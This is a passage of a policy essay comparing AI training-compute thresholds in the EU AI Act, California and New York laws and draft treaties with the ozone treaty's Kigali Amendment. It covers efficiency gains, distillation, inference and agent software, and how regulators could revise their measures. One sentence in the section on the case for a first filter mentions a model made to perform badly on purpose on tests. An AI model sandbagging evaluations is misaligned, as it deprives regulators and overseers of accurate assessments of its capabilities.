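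The last two rows come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The author took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, found those that reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of improvement at that level. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60 times.

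MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure how quickly developers catch up with a level someone else has already reached. They also include training after pre-training. The method is sensitive to small samples, though, and the Epoch AI essay notes that lines fitted to a handful of models have sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. The MIRI author expects a rate of about 20 times over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200.

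Even at the lowest rate in the table, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. The Kigali Amendment's limits are percentages of a baseline, so a uniform change in GWPs cancels out, but a compute threshold is an absolute number, so falling compute requirements change which capabilities it covers.

A single correction might not suit every model either. In an experiment described in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both amounts are far below any legal threshold, so it is uncertain how much the gain varies among the largest models.

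### GPT-5 and training after pre-training

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but had probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. From about September 2024, developers used this method to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

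Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could cut the first figure to $20 million and get the same result. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

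The size of the change can also be estimated on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, which is 0.56 below GPT-5. With an unchanged training recipe, a gain of 0.56 would take e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28, times the compute. Replacing 0.168 with the *k* values of the individual LLaMA families gives estimates from 16 to about 110 times. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of this, since GPT-5 probably also had better data and took the tests at a setting that let it reason for longer. Still, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

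This gap may close. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 model, but there is no known public figure for its training compute against which to test the prediction.

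The episode also weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training compute. When they recommended this in 2024, later training was a small part of the total. If later training becomes nearly as large as pre-training, leaving it out would miss much of the compute that makes a model capable. The EU's cumulative count is better on this point, though harder to calculate.

### Distillation into smaller models

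Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to the Epoch AI essay on AI progress, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and only 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model, and the same ratios may not hold for today's largest ones.

If it did hold, a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴. The teacher would be above every threshold in the table of laws, and the student would be below all the general ones. Counting the compute used to generate the artificial data might not change this. A teacher that uses 200 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which would bring the student's total to only 6.4 × 10²⁴.

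The result depends on whether the student model's count should include the compute used to train its teacher, a question Epoch AI raises about synthetic data in general. The ozone treaty draws a similar boundary by excluding the gas inside an imported refrigerator from the importing country's count. That works for gas because each kilogram is still counted once, in some country's total, but one teacher model can pass on its capabilities to any number of students.

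As signed, New York's RAISE Act can also cover a student model distilled from a model above the act's threshold. California's law has no such clause, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency gains, so their factor of six does not cover distillation.

Small models matter because they are easy to spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. Once people have downloaded such a model, a regulator cannot easily control how they use it.

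### Computation and software added after training

A user can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Suppose that a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing a working attack on a computer system, and that the user can test whether each attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts**

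If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give over 99 per cent. The model's training compute does not change. The gain is smaller when the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or when the model keeps making the same mistake.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches duties to inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured.

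One proposed remedy is a combined score. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of the two kinds of compute, each with its own weight:

**score = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute)**

If training and inference compute had equal weights, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute and a hundred times its inference compute would get the same score. However, a model has no single amount of inference compute, because each user decides how long to run it. A regulator would also have to choose between compute per task, which affects what the model can do, and total compute for all users, which more closely measures how widely people use it.

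Agent software raises capability in a similar way, by letting a model search the web, run code, keep notes and try again after a failure. There is less evidence on how much it adds by itself. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, but that range also covers methods such as fine-tuning. Ho and colleagues drew part of their data from outside tests that often gave different models different supporting software, so some of the capability they attribute to a model may come from that software.

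### From capability to harm

Researchers have tested the link between capability and harm less systematically than the link between compute and capability. Harm may depend on a particular skill, while compute predicts general ability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, slightly above the 1.97 of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. But Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, coding ability is probably a better guide than the overall score.

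The gap between compute and risk is wider for specialised models. Heim and Koessler say that tools that predict protein structures or design biological molecules generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters more. The 2023 US order gave models trained mainly on biological sequences their own threshold, a thousandth of the general one. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a suitable measure for the most specialised of these tools, because researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute and because a low threshold would cover many more developers.

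Even a direct test of a dangerous skill can overstate a model's risk. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests that randomised trials with non-experts would be more convincing.

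Harm also depends on things outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. If software companies used a model to fix security flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, greater capability could reduce the damage from cyberattacks.

### Corrected weights and missing harms

Some of these problems resemble a GWP that needs revising, and others resemble HFCs under an ozone limit.

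| Development | Effect on the training count | Closest parallel in the ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | The same capability has a lower count | A GWP that needs revising |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Small at first, but growing; zero if only pre-training counts | Partly a revised GWP, partly HFCs |
| Distillation | Includes the student's training but usually not the teacher's | Gas inside an imported refrigerator |
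| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | None | HFCs under an ozone limit |
| Tools and agent software | None | HFCs under an ozone limit |
| Specialised biological models | Low | Halons, which have a separate ceiling |

To account for better algorithms and data, a regulator could lower the threshold or use "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor. If a new training recipe is six times as efficient as a reference recipe, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁵. But if the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, the range Ho and colleagues found for a year's progress, the same run could count as anything from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶. It could then fall above or below a threshold of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now because its value depends on the choice of performance test and calculating it may require confidential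 information from the developer.

No correction of this kind would account for longer reasoning or agent software, because a regulator who knew a model's exact training compute still would not know how many attempts its users would make or what tools they would connect to it.

The parallel with HFCs is imperfect, however, because agent software needs a trained model to work, and every trained model has used some training compute. Legislators could therefore set the compute threshold low enough to cover models that become dangerous only with extra inference or tools. No percentage limit in ODP-tonnes could have covered HFCs, because their ozone depletion potential is zero. A lower compute threshold would, however, make the list of regulated models much longer, and most of the models on it would be harmless.

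### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a way to select models for closer examination, not as a goal in itself. Heim and Koessler would also use compute to select models, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards each one needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful.

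The alternatives to a compute threshold are hard to use before a model is trained. A regulator may want the developer to protect the model from theft during training, before there is a finished model to test. Even once the model exists, small changes in the wording of a question can alter test results, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A developer could also choose favourable tests or make the model perform badly on purpose. A compute threshold is harder to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

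This defence largely answers the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. Under the EU AI Act, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so wrongly including a model leads to some extra paperwork and testing. The defence works less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the developer has no duty to run a test that could correct the mistake. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says thresholds are effective only if models that can be trained below them remain non-dangerous.

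The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough, but someone must notice the model first. Heim and Koessler also suggest lowering a threshold about tenfold to allow for future improvements after pre-training. This margin would have covered Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training. If it also had to cover better algorithms and data, it would last only about 15 months at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

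In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual. The shift to reasoning models came faster than their forecast implied, but pre-training still matters. A compute threshold can still identify many of the models most worth examining, as long as regulators do not treat everything below it as safe.

### Hooker's critique, and rules for developers or capabilities

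Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and concluded that fixed thresholds were likely to fail.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, and a small model may be trained on far more of it. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. Even so, the developments of 2025 support Hooker's claim that the relationship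 between compute and risk was changing quickly.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that a threshold is meant to be a first filter. Their reply is fair where a law follows the threshold with tests, but not where the law leaves all smaller models unexamined. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, even if more training would make the model more reliable.

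A law could instead regulate the developer. California's law partly does this by placing extra duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These duties still depend on compute, because they apply only to companies that have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A measure based on a company's research computing would have given a different result from training compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its flagship model fell. A rule based on research computing would also cover experiments and models that a company uses only internally, but it would miss a small company that distils or modifies someone else's model. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller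 companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk.

Rules based on capability are more closely tied to harm, but someone has to test or predict the capability. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, would include models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach is more workable. It uses compute to select models for testing, then uses the test results to determine which safeguards apply. A regulator could also select models that were distilled from a covered model or have a large number of users, so that low training compute alone would not exempt a model.

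### What developers do not publish

Developers publish so little about how they train their leading closed models, which outsiders cannot download, that it is hard to say how far compute and capability have separated in 2026. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says that companies may not disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use. The Epoch AI essay on AI progress says that public data on training after pre-training are too sparse to show a reliable trend. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* only from LLaMA models, the latest of which Meta released in 2024.

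Scientists can check governments' reports of HFC-23 emissions by measuring the air. Regulators could ask chip suppliers how much computing an AI developer used, but they could not tell from the total how much went into one model. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. To apply a threshold, a regulator would need the developer's own records to separate these uses.

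## Whether AI rules can change their measure as Kigali did

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could not control HFCs by correcting an ozone-depletion figure, so in Kigali they added a second unit, CO2 equivalents. Lawmakers who use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate have a similar choice between moving the threshold, changing which operations count towards it, and measuring something else as well. EU regulators can do most of this without a new law, but California's legislature has kept the decision for itself.

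### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high impact capabilities". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, from the EU's official guide to the law, gives the text as of July 2026. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a number the EU kept when it amended the Act that year. Paragraph 3 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art".

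The Commission makes such changes by delegated act, a measure it can adopt on its own within legal limits. It must first consult experts from every member state, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three (paragraph 6). A change therefore takes three to six months from adoption, or less if both bodies say early that they won't object. Drafting takes additional time. An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes about a year.

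The Commission can probably add a new measure in the same way. It says in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that it could adjust the threshold's value or introduce additional thresholds. A footnote in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) implies that a new benchmark or indicator could by itself oblige a developer to notify the Commission. It is less certain that a delegated act could remove compute altogether, because EU treaties allow such acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a court might consider the choice of measure essential. But the Commission would hardly need to remove compute to follow Kigali's example, since the negotiators there kept ODP when they added CO2 equivalents.

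The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Article 52(4), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lets the Commission update these criteria by delegated act. The Commission can therefore already consider some of what a count of training operations leaves out, but only for one model at a time.

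The rules for counting compute are the quickest to change. The 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Developers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Developers need not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a teacher model for distillation.

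That last exclusion can matter more than the threshold. In the earlier example of a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the student's total of 6.4 × 10²⁴ is below the EU threshold. Counting the teacher's training as well would raise the total to about 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times as high and well above the threshold.

The European Commission says that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and that it can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever experience requires. In April 2025 it proposed a compute threshold above which it would generally treat a model as general-purpose. By July it had already changed the threshold to 10²³, because some of its original examples were research models that it did not think the law should cover.

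### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

When scientists revise a gas's global warming potential (GWP), it is clear what the new number should estimate. A revised compute threshold could have either of two aims, one of which would require raising the threshold and the other lowering it.

One aim is to keep the rules focused on the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. If that is the aim, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. It also notes that Article 51(3) has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

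The other aim is to keep covering models that can do a particular dangerous thing. The threshold should then fall, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Starting from 10²⁵ in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, the two aims give very different results after two years:

| Aim | Assumed yearly change | Threshold in August 2026 (FLOP) |
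|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the leading models | Rises fourfold | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Keep covering the same capability | Falls sixfold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The first threshold is 576 times the second. The exact ratio depends on uncertain growth rates, but the two thresholds would still diverge if growth were slower.

The second aim makes more sense for preventing harm. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears. If the Montreal Protocol had covered only gases as destructive as the strongest ozone depleters, it would never have limited HCFC-22. Regulators also have reasons to follow the leading models, because their staff is limited, the newest capabilities are the least understood, and defences against older ones may improve. A regulator could do both by using a rising compute threshold to decide which models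 to examine first and a fixed test of dangerous capability for the rest. But it would have to state the two aims separately, because no single number can serve both.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) directs the state's Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold, need updating. The department can recommend a new number or a new measure, but only the legislature can adopt it.

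The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Compute is the better measure on both criteria. A test of dangerous capabilities fails the first because nobody can run it on a model that does not yet exist. The legislature could still add such a test as a second trigger for finished models.

New York's RAISE Act sets its thresholds in the statute itself, and the legislature can change the numbers or the measure by passing a new law. It can act on any evidence it finds persuasive, and as fast as politics allows.

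Two other American rules gave officials more power. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 let the US Secretary of Commerce revise its threshold, and a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 would have let a state agency do the same. Because the order relied on executive power alone, President Biden could set a national threshold in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, but his successor could revoke it just as easily in January 2025. A threshold in a statute is harder to abolish, though it is also harder to update.

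### A draft treaty with a yearly review

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a much stricter rule. Governments would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Miotti calls both thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expects governments to lower them as algorithms improve. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and a future international agency would take over adjusting them.

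The draft sets the thresholds in compute only "initially", which leaves room for another measure. But its articles on yearly reviews give no voting rule, so it is unclear what happens if governments disagree. Without something like the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote, a single government might be able to block every revision.

Miotti also includes a government ban on human-level AI and superintelligence that would apply however little compute their developers used. The ban would cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but someone would first have to show that the model was human-level or superintelligent.

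The draft's definition of FLOP could accidentally repeat the HFC problem. It refers to operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which is faster. Read literally, the definition would count most of a modern training run as zero. A court might read it more broadly, but the EU guidelines avoid the problem by counting every operation equally, whatever its precision.

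| Rule | Who can change the number | Who can change the measure | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission can probably add one; removing compute is legally uncertain | Three to six months after adoption |
| California | The legislature, with yearly advice | The legislature | As long as a new statute takes |
| New York | The legislature | The legislature | As long as a new statute takes |
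| Draft treaty of 2023 | Member governments, later an agency | Left open | Yearly reviews |
| Montreal Protocol since Kigali | The parties, by adjustment | The parties, by amendment | About a year for an adjustment; seven years from proposal to adoption for Kigali |

### What the parties had ready in Kigali

The Kigali Amendment relied on institutions and methods that the ozone treaty had built up over decades, and it added a few of its own. AI rules have some equivalents:

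| What Kigali used | EU AI Act | California | Draft treaty of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing expert panels | A scientific panel and other advisers | A state department | Research by a future agency |
| A forum with authority | The Commission, Parliament and Council | The legislature | A yearly conference |
| A published table of weights | None | None | None |
| Converted baselines | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
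| The old unit kept alongside | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| An easier route for later revisions | Delegated acts | None | Adjustment by the agency |

The EU's experts have a less regular role than the treaty's panels, which publish assessments every four years whether or not anyone has proposed a change. The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a particular model, and under Recital 111, the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, should consult scientists, industry and civil society about thresholds. But Article 51 does not require anyone to publish a regular estimate of how well training compute predicts capability. Such a report would be fairly cheap and would help Parliament and the Council decide whether to object to a new threshold.

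The experts would also need better data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. The EU guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in these reports, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be above the threshold. GWPs are at least as uncertain, but the treaty fixes their values, so countries apply the same weight to the same gas.

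No current AI law has a table of weights like the one in Annex F. The nearest equivalent was in the revoked US order, whose separate threshold for biological models had the same effect as counting each of their operations a thousand times. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes something more general. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training and issue tradable permits for it. Each developer would need:

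**permits = training compute × risk multiplier**

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. A run of 10²⁶ operations would require permits for 5 × 10²⁵ operations if the developer had strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, or for 2 × 10²⁶ if it had weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2.

Christoph's multiplier looks like the GWP in the formula for a calculated level, but it works differently. The GWP of HFC-125 is the same for every company, and it does not fall when a company builds refrigerators that leak less. The multiplier depends on both how dangerous a model is and how well its developer guards it. That gives developers a reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to dispute every evaluation. Under the EU guidelines, a developer cannot escape classification by pointing to its safeguards, although they count towards its duty to reduce the risk.

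### Quotas and thresholds

AI law has one large advantage over the ozone treaty, because it can usually change its measure without setting new baselines. Kigali needed new baselines because its limits are national quotas, whereas most AI thresholds only determine whether certain duties apply. If the EU added a test of models' hacking ability, it would not have to work out how capable each company's models were in 2024.

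This removes much of what made Kigali difficult to negotiate. Countries argued over baseline years and HCFC credits because these determined how much gas they could use for decades. A developer that crosses a new AI threshold has to test its model, report on it and reduce the risks, but can usually keep selling the model. Developers will lobby against these requirements, but the burden is much smaller than losing part of a national quota.

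Some developing countries may have inflated their baselines under Kigali, but the EU Act has no baselines, so a company gains nothing by using extra compute this year. A new measure would still need a transition period, because it could suddenly cover models already on sale. The EU has set such a period once, giving developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

The advantage disappears if AI rules ration compute or ban models. Christoph's permit system would have a cap, and a regulator that handed out permits according to past use would create the same incentive as Kigali's future baseline years. He suggests auctioning permits instead, which would avoid this, and spending some of the revenue on auditing in countries that lack the capacity. But a regulator could also issue too many permits, as happened at first in the EU's carbon market, which Christoph uses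 as an example. Their price crashed before regulators tightened the cap. Kigali's baselines for developing countries were generous too, and the parties have not tightened them.

A ban on possessing models raises a different difficulty, because each time governments lowered the threshold or changed the measure, they would make more existing copies illegal. Miotti's draft would prohibit developing, possessing or using a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1-0528 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training alone, and people around the world have already downloaded it. The Kigali Amendment avoids this problem because it limits the new supply of HFCs and lets people keep the refrigerators they have.

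### Harm per unit

A tonne of HFC-125 traps the same amount of heat whoever releases it, and physicists can estimate how much. Nobody can make a similar estimate of the harm from 10²⁵ training operations. Christoph himself says that "compute is not harm", and a precedent built on global warming potentials may not have much to offer a field that has no comparable measure.

GWP is partly a convention, since the parties could have measured warming over 20 years instead of 100. That choice affects how much warming at different times counts, but everyone agrees that HFC-125 traps heat. In AI, experts disagree about more basic matters, such as whether a model that is good at biology is more dangerous than one that is good at hacking, and how likely either is to cause a disaster.

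The Kigali Amendment offers a partial answer to how rules can cover different harms without a common unit. The parties never agreed how many tonnes of CO2e would be as bad as one ODP-tonne. They avoided the question by keeping separate accounts, with separate limits, for ozone-depleting substances and HFCs. AI regulators could likewise set one test for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, without deciding how much of one risk equals how much of the other.

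AI rules would still need a good measure for each risk, and current tests are not good enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally regard testing as an immature science. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A regulator therefore could not publish a table of harm scores and expect it to last ten years, as the treaty's GWPs have.

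Test results can still be useful without such precision. When a developer above the EU threshold argues that its model should be exempt, the European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them, as part of the evidence. The developer must make the case, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. The same kind of evidence could be used to bring in a model below the threshold. A false alarm would lead to some additional testing, so the test would not have to be as reliable as one that decided how much of a product a country could sell.

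### Counting use instead of training

The Kigali Amendment changed the weights but still mostly counted production, imports and exports. Chemical plants and customs offices already recorded tonnes, and the parties only had to extend licensing to new gases. AI rules may need a bigger change, because no new weight for training compute would account for longer reasoning or agent software.

Measuring use is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that, for a widely used model, the total compute used to answer users can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, and that work may be spread across many data centres. Cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips, for billing, but one company's records do not show a customer's use of other clouds or its own machines. Meters built into the chips could in theory fill the gap. *Hardware-Level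 Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so widespread metering could take as long as the Kigali negotiations did.

Users are easier to count, at least for models that people reach through a developer's own service. Recital 111 allows thresholds to take the number of users into account, and the Commission's research centre has published an outside study of the idea, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could affect, but not what one determined attacker could do with it. Developers also cannot reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download.

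The Kigali Amendment added one new kind of count, of the HFC-23 that factories emit, and the result is not encouraging. The official figures for HFC-23 are further from reality than any others under the amendment, with roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained. Extending the treaty's existing records to new gases was much easier than measuring emissions at each plant.

AI regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by having developers test, before release, how well a model performs with common tools and a large, stated amount of inference compute. One test would cover all customers, so nobody would have to monitor each of them. Governments regulate air conditioners this way, testing each design under standard conditions instead of metering every household. The EU guidelines already advise developers who seek an exemption to describe the tools their model is expected to use. Developers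 would have to repeat the test from time to time, because better agent software would make the result outdated.

### Substitutes and "safer HFC technology"

The parties could accept limits on HFCs partly because companies were already selling alternatives. A powerful AI model has no equally clear substitute, because the same abilities often make it both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws can help people fix them or exploit them.

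A lack of substitutes is not a serious problem for most current AI laws. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, which they can do without replacing the model. Substitutes matter much more for proposals to cap or ban advanced AI, because these would leave users without something they want.

One such proposal relies on the ozone treaty as a precedent. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that a single international institution should develop advanced AI and governments should ban such work everywhere else. Their conclusion praises the Montreal Protocol for moving the world from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". That passage does not mention that HFCs warm the climate, or that by 2023 the treaty's parties had spent years trying to reduce them.

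HFCs were indeed safer for the ozone layer, and the phase-out of CFCs was a success. But the example supports a different lesson, that a substitute can look safe because the rule in force does not measure the harm the substitute does.

Hausenloy and colleagues' own plan carries a similar risk. The institution would look for safer designs, including ways to get the same capability from smaller "black-box" models, whose inner workings people do not understand. Measured by training compute, a smaller model would look like an improvement. But they warn that if these methods became public, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make those much more capable. They want researchers to vet such work carefully before sharing it. They also accept that there is little evidence so far that safer designs will work, and that these designs may perform somewhat worse.

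The proposal would lower the threshold when better algorithms reduce the compute that advanced models need. Like revising a gas's global warming potential, this changes a value but keeps the same measure, so it would not capture gains from inference compute or better tools. The proposal also calls for the institution's monitoring to be flexible enough to take account of new capabilities, which could include adding another measure.

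### Seven years is a long time in AI

The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate. By the lowest estimates, AI training becomes about three times as efficient each year. If that rate continued for seven years, a capability that needed 10²⁵ operations at the start would need only about 5 × 10²¹ at the end. Nobody knows whether it will continue, but an AI rule that took as long to change could be badly out of date before the change was made.

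Choosing the unit caused very little of the Kigali Amendment's delay. The IPCC had published GWPs long before, and the first proposals could use them. The parties spent the time deciding whether the treaty had authority over HFCs, who would pay, and how soon developing countries would have to act. EU law has already settled the question of authority within the EU, and the other two questions hardly arise there, so the Commission could add a measure in less than a year. A worldwide AI treaty would face all three questions, and it would start without the ozone treaty's members, panels or fund.

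A power to act quickly may go unused. The EU threshold is still at its original value, even though reasoning models have since weakened the link between training compute and capability. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have not revised their GWPs either, but that matters less because their limits are set relative to baselines, which would offset most of the effect of any change.

Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Delegated acts would be too slow for that unless Parliament and the Council repeatedly waived their objection period, although the Commission could update its guidelines more often. Stability matters less for AI than for refrigerants, since air conditioners can run for twenty years and developers often replace a leading model within one or two. But developers plan large training runs well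 in advance, and a threshold that changed every two months could change during one. The regulator would then have to specify which version applied to runs already under way.
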